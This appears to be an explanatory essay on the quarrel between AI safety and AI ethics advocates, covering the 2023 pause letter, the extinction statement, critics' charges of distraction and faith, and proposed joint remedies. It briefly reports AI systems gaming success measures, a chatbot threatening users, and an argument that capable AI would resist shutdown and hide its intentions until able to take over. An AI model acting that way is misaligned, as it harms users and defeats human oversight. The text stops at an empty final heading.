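# Present and future AI harms as complementary: how AI safety advocates answered ethics critics, and how the critics responded

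## Background: two camps and the charge of a distracting faith

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who work on harm from artificial intelligence. AI safety focuses mainly on severe harm from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control over them. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability, labor, privacy and power in systems already in use. The two have quarreled openly since at least 2023, largely over existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Critics from AI ethics say talk of this risk distracts from harms that AI already causes, and some compare belief in it to a religion. Many safety advocates answer that present and future harms have common causes and remedies, so the two camps should be allies.

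### What each field studies

Fear of machines slipping out of human control is older than either field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines come closer to dominance as they grow more efficient. AI safety in its present form began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked what would happen if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at almost any task, and then something far more intelligent. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into an engineering agenda. It set out five problems: systems may do damage on the way to a goal, game the measure of their success, outgrow their supervisors'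 ability to check them, explore in dangerous ways, or fail when conditions differ from those of their training.

Many of the people and much of the money in AI safety came from two neighboring movements, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible by using evidence and reasoning. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the field as an "epistemic community," a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed a good part of it through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt.

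AI ethics came out of longer traditions of research on technology and society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm, and its researchers focused on the experience of affected communities. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is a prominent researcher in the field. She studied bias in facial-recognition software, co-founded Black in AI and co-led a Google team on AI ethics until Google fired her in December 2020 (Stanford HAI, *Timnit Gebru*, 2022).

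The two fields began forming institutions at almost the same time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the ethics side's Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning to December 2014 and the Puerto Rico conference on safe and beneficial AI to January 2015. The two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of its newest work appears in preprints and blog posts.

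According to Roytburg and Miller, the deepest difference is that safety researchers see a problem of control where ethics researchers see a problem of justice. If a bank's model turned down reliable borrowers from poor districts, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher would ask what history of unequal lending the data reflected, who decided to deploy the model, and how a rejected borrower can appeal.

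The boundary between the two camps is partly a matter of naming. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the way safety researchers and organizations think and talk is in tension with the simplest account of the field, on which any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. That account would include all AI ethics work with the same aim. The quarrel of 2023 makes sense only if "AI safety" is used more narrowly.

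### The pause letter and the answer to it

The quarrel reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter is dated March 22 and was circulating by March 29, when Daily Nous published its text in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). FLI asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. FLI counts 31,810 signatures.

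The letter's reasons for a pause ranged from near-term to long-term risks: machine propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. The letter does not mention bias or discrimination. Besides the pause, FLI wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, audits, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

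To support its opening claim that AI poses profound risks, FLI cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, in the same footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." This 2021 paper criticized the environmental impact and biases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It was written by the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They did not welcome the citation and responded on March 31 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after her dismissal from Google.

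They did agree with some of FLI's recommendations, such as provenance and watermarking systems, which they said they had proposed themselves in 2021 (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). The two sides' proposals overlapped enough that a legislator could have drafted several clauses neither would have opposed. FLI asked for audits and liability. The four authors, whom Coldewey (2023) quotes at length in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for what their products put out.

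The disagreement was over where the danger lay. In the authors' view "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals and turned attention to imaginary digital minds. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* gives the three dangers they named instead:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, to the profit of a few;
- synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the information ecosystem;
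- power collects in a few hands and deepens inequality.

They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to a technological future already on its way. They argued that companies had chosen to race to build larger models for profit, and that a different choice was possible. On that view, a pause does not address the problem because it changes only the speed of the race. Roytburg and Miller list broad support for the 2023 moratorium as common ground between the two communities, which is hard to reconcile with this statement.

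Part of the objection was about who was behind the letter. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter asserted priorities that benefited supporters of FLI, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. She also said that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have."

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which carries the same date as the DAIR statement, though FLI reserved the right to keep updating it. The staff listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labor and the environment, and called these harms "deeply concerning." They pointed to FLI's earlier support for the EU AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons, and wrote that the challenges were "not mutually exclusive." This is an early case of the both-and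 framing, the claim that people can and should tackle present harms and future risks together. The letter itself, which thousands of people signed, had no such passage.

### The extinction statement

In early May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about the dangers of digital intelligence. In a CNN interview he described Gebru's concerns as less "existential" than his own. Technology experts who identified themselves with the "global majority" replied in Coding Rights' *Open letter to news media and policy makers*, which Free Press also published. They rejected the premise "that only wealthy white men get to decide" what counts as an existential threat, and wrote that technology had always posed one to marginalized communities.

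On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023), including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had not signed the March letter, complaining that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted. The new statement, at 22 words, had hardly more nuance. It also contained no specific demands of companies, which probably made it easier for their heads to sign.

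The material accompanying the sentence on extinction mentioned present harms, but the sentence itself did not. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentioned a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks and said that people found it difficult to voice the most severe ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and called it crucial to address the harm that people around the world already feel from AI. The Center developed this position in a policy paper the same year. However, the signers had endorsed only the sentence on extinction, which was the part most newspaper readers saw.

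### Two different accusations

Critics have accused this kind of campaigning of distracting people, which is a claim about its effects, and of relying on a fantasy, which is a claim about the belief behind it. They have often made both accusations together, as DAIR did in March 2023 when it warned that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (reproduced in Axbom, 2023).

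The distraction charge is that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or law away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice," in which equality has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative risks. In a passage that doesn't mention religion, AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* complained that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and that a pause distracted from harder policy questions, such as whether to tax AI companies to fund the arts. It granted that somebody needs to think about AI's long-term impact.

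News coverage, budgets and bills can in principle show whether the diversion happens. The answer does not depend on whether AI really threatens extinction, since a fear can crowd out other concerns or leave them untouched whether or not it is well founded. But whether a diversion would be *wrong* depends partly on the size of the risk. Roytburg and Miller describe the risks as low-probability, a description that people who worry about extinction mostly reject. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan observes that these people generally expect advanced AI very soon, and that no significant number of them have reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance.

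The faith charge is that belief in existential risk from AI works like a religion or cult rather than a finding. Its main text is a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres summarize their thesis that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a set of overlapping movements concerned with remaking humanity through technology, improving human reasoning, or doing the most good over the very long run.

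Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out the argument. Twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and the later movements descend from it or share its members. All of them have an eschatology in which AGI brings paradise if its makers align it with human values and doom if they do not. Several billionaires who hold such views, or share their vision of the future, have financed the work. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who pursues AGI subscribes to these ideas. They also make the distraction charge, arguing that the pursuit of AGI diverts resources from more useful research and that the word "safety" helps companies avoid accountability for harm they are already doing.

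The comparison with religion has continued. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres pointed to cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, as a promise of resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, called the movement "incredibly religious" and more influential than most of the world's religions.

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, reporting about money and connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Such material can show where ideas came from, who is associated with them and what they resemble, but it cannot show that the forecast is false. A true belief may have disreputable origins, and a warning about any sufficiently powerful technology will tend to include both a paradise and a catastrophe. Brennan objects that the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research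 indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice premises the two men share, but thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven ideas as holding them all. In Brennan's view, the real dispute is over the factual question of whether AI might drive humanity extinct within decades.

That seems right about the truth of the belief, but it doesn't answer a more modest version of the charge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that fuses moral convictions with knowledge claims and spreads both through its own forums, forecasts and prizes. It does not call the field a religion. If people in such a community mostly learn from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

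Safety advocates can answer the distraction charge by offering to work on present harms, because money and votes that go to those harms are not going elsewhere. The offer does little to answer the faith charge. Someone who regards safety advocates as heirs to a eugenic creed has a reason to reject even a bill in which every clause looks sound, and Bender and Gebru have since given more reasons to refuse.

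### Degrees of reciprocation

Reciprocation is the other side's return of an offer of common cause. It comes in degrees, which can be put in order by how much each asks of the party that returns the offer:

1. **Silence.** The other side does not respond.
2. **Separate support for the same bill.** Both sides back a measure, each for its own reasons and in its own name.
3. **A joint signature.** Both put their names to one text, which one side or a third party may have written.
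4. **Jointly written demands.** Both have a hand in the wording and so in deciding what to ask for.
5. **Accepting a cost for the other side's cause.** One side spends money or influence, or gives up something it wanted, for a goal that matters mainly to the other.

Open rejection is also an answer, but it offers nothing in return and is not on the scale. The DAIR statement was mostly a rejection. Its position on watermarking came close to the second step, though there was no bill to support.

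Safety advocates' support for AI ethics causes can be judged on the same scale. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation," in which people invoke the other community's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their own methods or priorities. FLI gave up nothing by citing "Stochastic Parrots" in a footnote to its letter, and the citation gave the paper's authors no say in the text. Even a jointly signed statement can require little of its signatories if one side wrote it and the other was free to ignore it afterward.

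## The case that present and future harms belong together

Safety advocates who call present and future harms complementary may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the two concerns do not conflict, so a legislator can worry about both biased hiring software and runaway AI without neglecting either. A stronger claim is that the harms share causes, such as opaque systems, haste and the concentration of power in a few companies. The strongest is that the same measures reduce both. Support for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one. For example, harms that share a cause may still need different remedies. Cigarettes cause both lung cancer and house fires, but smoke alarms reduce only the harm from fires.

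### No conflict

Read literally, the distraction charge assumes that public attention is fixed. Some safety advocates answer that hardly anyone objects to talk of police incompetence because it distracts from police corruption. Newspapers have no fixed quota of police stories, and an editor who has just run one about incompetence will probably be more interested in corruption. Critics also don't seem to apply the charge to other causes. They don't ask campaigners for health-care reform to keep quiet so that climate change gets more attention.

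Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, makes the point more cautiously in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He considers safety and ethics as parts of a larger field, the study of what AI does to society. If the attention and money available to that field are fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But if alarm about safety makes people take the whole field more seriously, the total grows, and ethics may end up better off. Häggström regards whether safety's gains help or hurt ethics as an empirical question, and the first studies suggest that they help. He had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

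Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined each premise of the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. (Uuk works for FLI, so the group is not neutral.) In their reconstruction, such talk distracts people through four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They argue that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they have money and power. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported,"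 though they allow that some distraction is possible. This conclusion concerns the critics' evidence and does not show that no diversion took place.

Some safety advocates suspect that the charge of distraction has lasted because the two camps compete for status, even if the issues themselves don't compete. On this view, anyone who backs action against extinction seems to concede that people like Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong, which affects how much the public trusts each of them on everything else. The police analogy fails here because the people who complain about incompetence and corruption are mostly the same people, not rival groups. This explanation of the critics' motives is speculative, and it may concede more to them than its proponents intend. If a committee gives its only seat for an AI expert to someone who knows little about discrimination, attention has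 moved away from present harms.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raises an objection that does not depend on attention being scarce. It argues that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from people who use it to accumulate power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement are the people best placed to do that. Focusing on rogue machines might therefore make the more likely danger worse. Campaigners could avoid this by choosing remedies that do not strengthen those leaders' companies, but then whether the two concerns conflict depends on the remedy rather than on the concerns themselves.

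### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan (2023), two of the volunteers who helped to word the extinction statement and gather its signatures, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future AI harms have common causes. They begin with a technical one: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. In one of their examples, a health-care algorithm was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because racism had held down spending on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.

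Their other cause is economic, since competition rewards companies that deploy early and weak accountability spares them the consequences. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan argue that if these causes persist while AI grows more capable, organizations will hand more and more of the economy and the military to systems whose goals may conflict with humanity's.

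The health-care case fits this argument well up to a point. A safety researcher can treat it as a small example of a larger problem, in which a system optimizes the measure its makers chose instead of what they wanted. Yet the measure went wrong because of how the health system had treated Black patients. If engineers learned to make a system do exactly what its owner intends, an insurer that intended to cut costs could get the same discriminatory result on purpose. Solving the technical problem helps the patients only if the owner means well, and ethics researchers have spent years documenting owners who did not.

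In 2023, some safety advocates made a more political version of the argument, in which AI companies are the common cause of present and future harms. If current models are crude imitators of text, companies do harm by giving them power over people's lives, and talk of AGI serves as an excuse. If the models are on the verge of superintelligence, the same companies are gambling with everyone's life. Either way, a handful of firms make decisions for the rest of humanity without asking, so both camps have reason to slow research, deflate hype and demand public scrutiny. These advocates concede that the ethics camp correctly identified the problem of corporate power, that their own camp may have sped up AI development, and that members of a broad coalition may start to hold back some of their views to suit their allies.

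People who accept this version of the case can agree on an opponent more easily than on a demand. They may all think OpenAI has too much power but disagree about whether to break it up, license it, nationalize it or close it. Licensing only a few trusted developers would reassure someone who fears a rogue system but alarm someone who fears a monopoly. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), the aims of AI policy are often in tension, and a measure that spreads AI across more developers may make any rule harder to enforce.

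Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their case for unity on how AI safety is defined. They want safety researchers to adopt in practice a broad definition that covers all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They judge this definition and its rivals by two tests: a good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and adopting it should lead to less harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition of AI safety limited to future catastrophes fits the research poorly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and many catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar ones. A language model can produce hate speech or instructions for a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. They also argue that, in practice, the narrow definition leads funders and governments to rule out useful researchers in advance, and lets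 companies talk about safety while resisting rules on the harms they are causing now. They therefore want AI companies to give up separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want the same conferences and journals to publish research on both kinds of harm.

Under the wider definition, work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically, which might worry a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it will still come first if it does the most to reduce harm. The two philosophers suspect that it doesn't, but someone who thinks extinction is likely within decades will conclude that it does. The wider definition puts both sides in the same field, though they still disagree about what the field should do first.

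It also excludes some of what ethics researchers care about most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count harm from the concentration of power as an AI safety issue, but they exclude much of the research on legitimacy and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, because that research does not aim to reduce harm. The political argument depends on legitimacy, or who has the right to decide. For example, a company could meet every safety standard and still have no right to run a welfare office.

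### Shared remedies in the 2023 policy paper

The Center for AI Safety's one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023) makes the strongest claim most plainly. The Center wrote that the aims of safety and ethics researchers overlap considerably, and it endorsed three existing proposals that it thought would serve both. Two came from an April brief by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, on general-purpose AI and the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft.

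The Center credited the brief to AI Now alone. According to the AI Now Institute, Gebru and her DAIR colleague Alex Hanna were also lead authors, so the Center was endorsing proposals by some of the safety camp's best-known critics. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) argued entirely from present harms. Models reproduce hate speech and repeat private phone numbers and medical documents, and companies can build tools on them that screen job applicants or borrowers. These companies cannot fix such faults because they have no access to the training data.

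The Center's first proposal was liability. One draft of the AI Act would have let a developer escape its duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions, and the Center wanted to close that loophole. Liability can reduce bias, because a company that has to pay for discrimination has a reason to look for it before release. But the victims must be able to find out what happened and prove it, which a rejected job applicant seldom can.

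The Center argues that liability reduces future risk by making companies treat safety as a priority instead of an afterthought. This is plausible for an accident that kills a hundred people, but weak for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds that amount, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra, and after an extinction nobody could bring a lawsuit.

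The second proposal was to scrutinize the whole product cycle, from collecting and labeling data through design and testing to use. This can help reduce bias directly, since an inspector can look for slurs in the training text or ask which groups are missing from the data. The brief also called for holding developers accountable for their design choices. The health-care algorithm's fault lay in one such choice, the choice of what to predict.

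The Center gave two ways that rules on training data could reduce future risk. First, they may prevent harm from "goal misspecification," in which developers give a system a faulty version of what they want. Second, a duty to source data responsibly would slow down research on more capable AI. The first argument works fairly well for misuse, because a developer who can filter hate speech out of training text can also filter out instructions for a weapon. It is much weaker for loss of control, since a system might acquire goals that no inspector could find by reading its data. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction charge, admit that on some accounts of existential risk, removing bias and toxicity from the data would do nothing to prevent it. The second approach might work, but only by delaying developers, and any sufficiently time-consuming rule would do that whether or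 not it reduced bias.

The brief also gave a warning that the Center did not take up. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues noted that no stable standard exists for evaluating general-purpose models, and that a law built on narrow tests could become a "superficial checkbox exercise." A facial-recognition system, for example, can score well overall and do much worse on women and racial minorities. Researchers can check a test for bias against the experience of the people affected, but they have no such check on a test for a catastrophe that has never happened.

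The third proposal, human oversight, came from the draft AI Act, which required that people be able to override a high-risk system's harmful decisions. Both steps are weak for this proposal. An official with the time and authority to disagree might have saved some of the Dutch families. But discrimination often shows up only across thousands of cases, so someone who reviews one file at a time may see nothing wrong. Officials may also defer to the system.

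As for future risk, the Center for AI Safety expected people in the loop to detect and disable hazardous systems in time. But on the usual argument for existential risk, as Häggström explains it, almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system a reason to avoid shutdown and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win. By the safety camp's own reasoning, human oversight is least reliable against the systems the camp fears most. It remains useful for weaker systems and for the period before stronger ones arrive.

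The paper makes a reasonable case for an alliance on particular laws, and the Center claimed only that the measures would help. Brauner and Chan's own list has similar strengths and gaps. Independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions and public money for research could serve both camps. Government monitoring of large amounts of computing power would have done little for the people in their examples, because the Dutch risk profiles and the health-care algorithm probably needed little of it.

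The more completely the remedies for present and future harms overlap, the less reason there is to mention extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on present problems, "without explicitly making existential risk a global priority." Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI endangers humanity only through human recklessness, greed and ignorance, which societies have reason to curb anyway. They answer that researchers may have to study catastrophes to learn which human failings matter most, and that humanity may get only one chance. This is a fair answer, but it means the remedies don't overlap completely. Safety advocates need enough overlap to justify an alliance and enough difference to justify a separate field. Brauner and Chan accept that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

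### Many harms and one demand

By 2026 safety groups were trying to reach a much larger public. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to tell their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Online creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total back Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a fall 2026 campaign. The Center for AI Safety pledged to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

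The campaign's list of harms begins with ones an ethics organization might raise: scams, deepfakes, undermined elections, artists competing with copies of themselves, and children growing up with algorithms their parents never chose. It ends with AI-designed pandemics, killer robots and extinction. The campaign then makes one demand, to "slow down AI." Under its proposal, governments would track and guard the specialized chips that frontier AI needs, much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. The United States, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together and enforce safety standards, with a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody would build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public consented.

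If governments agreed to a slowdown tomorrow, people would still use existing tools to clone voices, run scams and make deepfakes, and companies would keep the models they had already trained on artists' work. A slowdown could still help by stopping some of these harms from getting worse. It would also give courts and legislatures time to catch up, though the plan includes no proposals for how they should use that time.

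Team Human differs most from the Center's 2023 paper where both address the same harm. Team Human asks how many times "no one" will "take responsibility when AI goes wrong." The 2023 paper proposed making developers liable, and it also proposed rules on training data to stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. Team Human's plan includes neither measure. The campaign still argues that the harms share a cause, haste, but it no longer pairs each present harm with a remedy.

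A practical defense is that petitions need a simple demand, and campaigning for a treaty does not prevent anyone from also campaigning for a liability law. Creators also had their own reasons for signing. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, which a slower build-out of data centers might do. Jenny Hoyos signed to fight AI misinformation, which is much less closely connected to the petition's demand.

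Still, the mismatch weakens the argument that present and future harms belong together. The more present harms a campaign names without seeking remedies for them, the more it looks like the co-optation that critics complain of, because it uses the victims' harms to support a demand that the safety camp chose. Other safety campaigns have matched their demands more closely to the harms they name. In February, the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced spending of six to seven figures per state on a campaign in states considering laws on safety, privacy, jobs and health care. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the names of unions and parents' groups alongside those of safety organizations.

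### What an alliance can prove about a belief

When safety advocates spend money and influence on present harms, they answer the charge that they distract from those harms. They do not answer the charge that their belief in future harms rests on faith. Critics may be glad to work with a safety group on a good liability law, but the group's support for the law is not evidence that AI will escape human control.

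The analogy with the police also fails here for a skeptic who thinks existential risk is imaginary, because police incompetence and corruption are both real. The skeptic will instead compare the situation to a movement that blames police misconduct on demonic possession. A police reformer might welcome the extra attention but would still want to say loudly that there are no demons, so that reformers wouldn't share the embarrassment when none appeared. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, calls existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story." Häggström agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere.

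Häggström therefore argues about the risk itself. His premises are that people can build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, that they can do so fairly soon, and that such a machine may develop dangerous goals unless its makers take great care. This argument addresses the faith charge because critics could refute it with evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave. Häggström acknowledges that the theory behind the last premise is not proved as a theorem is.

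Cooperation might help indirectly by exposing safety researchers, who mostly learn from one another, to outside criticism. If they had to present their forecasts at the joint conferences that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, they would face reviewers who did not share their assumptions, and agreement that survived such review would deserve more weight. But the critics would have to want to take part. According to Häggström, Torres distrusts even the safety advocates who call for a slowdown, and expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they think the machines are under control. A bill that both camps support today could not guarantee what the safety advocates would do then.

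## The case for refusing the offer

Timnit Gebru and the Center for AI Safety both want AI companies to pay for the damage they do, but Gebru and several colleagues still decline to ally with safety advocates. They think that safety and ethics were never a single field and so can't be reunited, and that warnings of doom advertise the product. They also think that new rules based on those warnings let companies escape the old ones, and that safety advocates took the word "safety" from engineers who used it more precisely. Some of these objections apply only to companies, but others also apply to people who have never worked for an AI company and want to stop all AI companies.

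### No common past

In 2023 two journalists asked Emily Bender about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She objected to the word both times and explained why in an essay that July, which the trade site OODA Loop quotes. She argued that the word implies safety and ethics were once one field, which she called ahistorical. She also disliked the word "debate" because it makes the two camps sound like they are offering rival answers to one question. In her view, one group was making noise about fantasies while the other was documenting what people were already doing in the name of AI.

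If she is right that the two fields never belonged together, a safety advocate who proposes reunion is inviting established researchers to join a project that other people started for other reasons, rather than asking both sides to drop a grievance. The researchers are free to say no without explaining themselves. Sharing a concern doesn't make two groups part of the same field. Epidemiologists and survivalists both worry about plagues, but nobody describes them as having split.

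Bender is largely right about the history, since the two fields began separately and with different questions. In a later article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) went further and argued that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth in 1956, and people have since used the idea to decide how to spend money and how to relate to each other. If she is right, "AI risk" is not one subject either, since software that scores loan applicants and a chatbot that flatters teenagers may have little in common besides the label.

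However, two groups can support the same bill without a shared history. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe safety and ethics as "two overlapping communities," and their current overlap is enough for an alliance. The overlap may also be larger than the public quarrel suggests. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports on a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers, which tested whether AI safety research matches the popular idea that the field exists to prevent extinction. The papers came from computer-science conferences, interdisciplinary journals and established safety-engineering outlets, and the article recommends focusing on measurable risks without ignoring unlikely catastrophes. A sample of peer-reviewed papers will tend to miss the forums and blog posts where much of the writing on extinction appears, so the review probably makes the field look less concerned with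 extinction than it is.

Bender's argument therefore works against one way of describing an alliance. It gives nobody a reason to vote against a good law.

### Doom as advertising

If a chief executive warns that the company's error-prone product may soon overpower humanity, the audience hears that the product is very capable, and fewer people ask about its mistakes. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes Gebru making this charge on Democracy Now! on October 1. She said Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems."

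She gave a longer account in November to Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She said people find it confusing that the same men promise utopia and threaten extinction. She hears one coded message in both claims, that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if the public makes the mistake of stopping them. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was not the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She also complained that reporters ask her how she knows that "magical machine gods don't exist," when they should ask the people who predict one.

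Gebru linked the latest warnings to the approaching stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defense contracts they want. She then said that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to list. Both claims may be true, but a theory that fits equally well whether or not the companies list is hard to test.

Independent advocates have nothing to sell, so the charge against them is different. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on the existential threat of AI. The speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, and the AI researcher David Krueger. When Krueger explained that people might lose control of autonomous agents rather than of chatbots, Bender replied that an agent is a "synthetic text extruding machine"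 that somebody has connected to other software. Hanna thought Krueger's talk of autonomy shifted blame away from the officials and managers who decide which critical systems to connect to these tools.

Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, compared this with the way people discuss nuclear weapons, an analogy safety advocates like. Nobody in those discussions treats the bomb as having a will of its own. People build it, own it and decide whether to use it. She thought the risk from AI also lies with people, whereas Tegmark and Krueger put it "squarely on AI itself."

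On this account, sincerity does not excuse activists who believe that machines will soon outthink everyone, because they are still repeating the companies' sales pitch for free.

The fullest reply was *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes extinction risk seriously. He points out that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Several insiders have also risked or given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September. The executives' fears are also older than their companies.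 Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

This rebuts the idea that executives invented the danger to raise their share price, but it is a weaker answer to critics who don't care what the executives believe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets the question of belief aside and calls such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms." She notes that the executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing, and that AI stocks fell in the days of the warnings. The fall counts against the idea that the warnings work as advertising, although a few days of trading prove little about their effect on customers or military leaders.

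### Faulty and powerful at once

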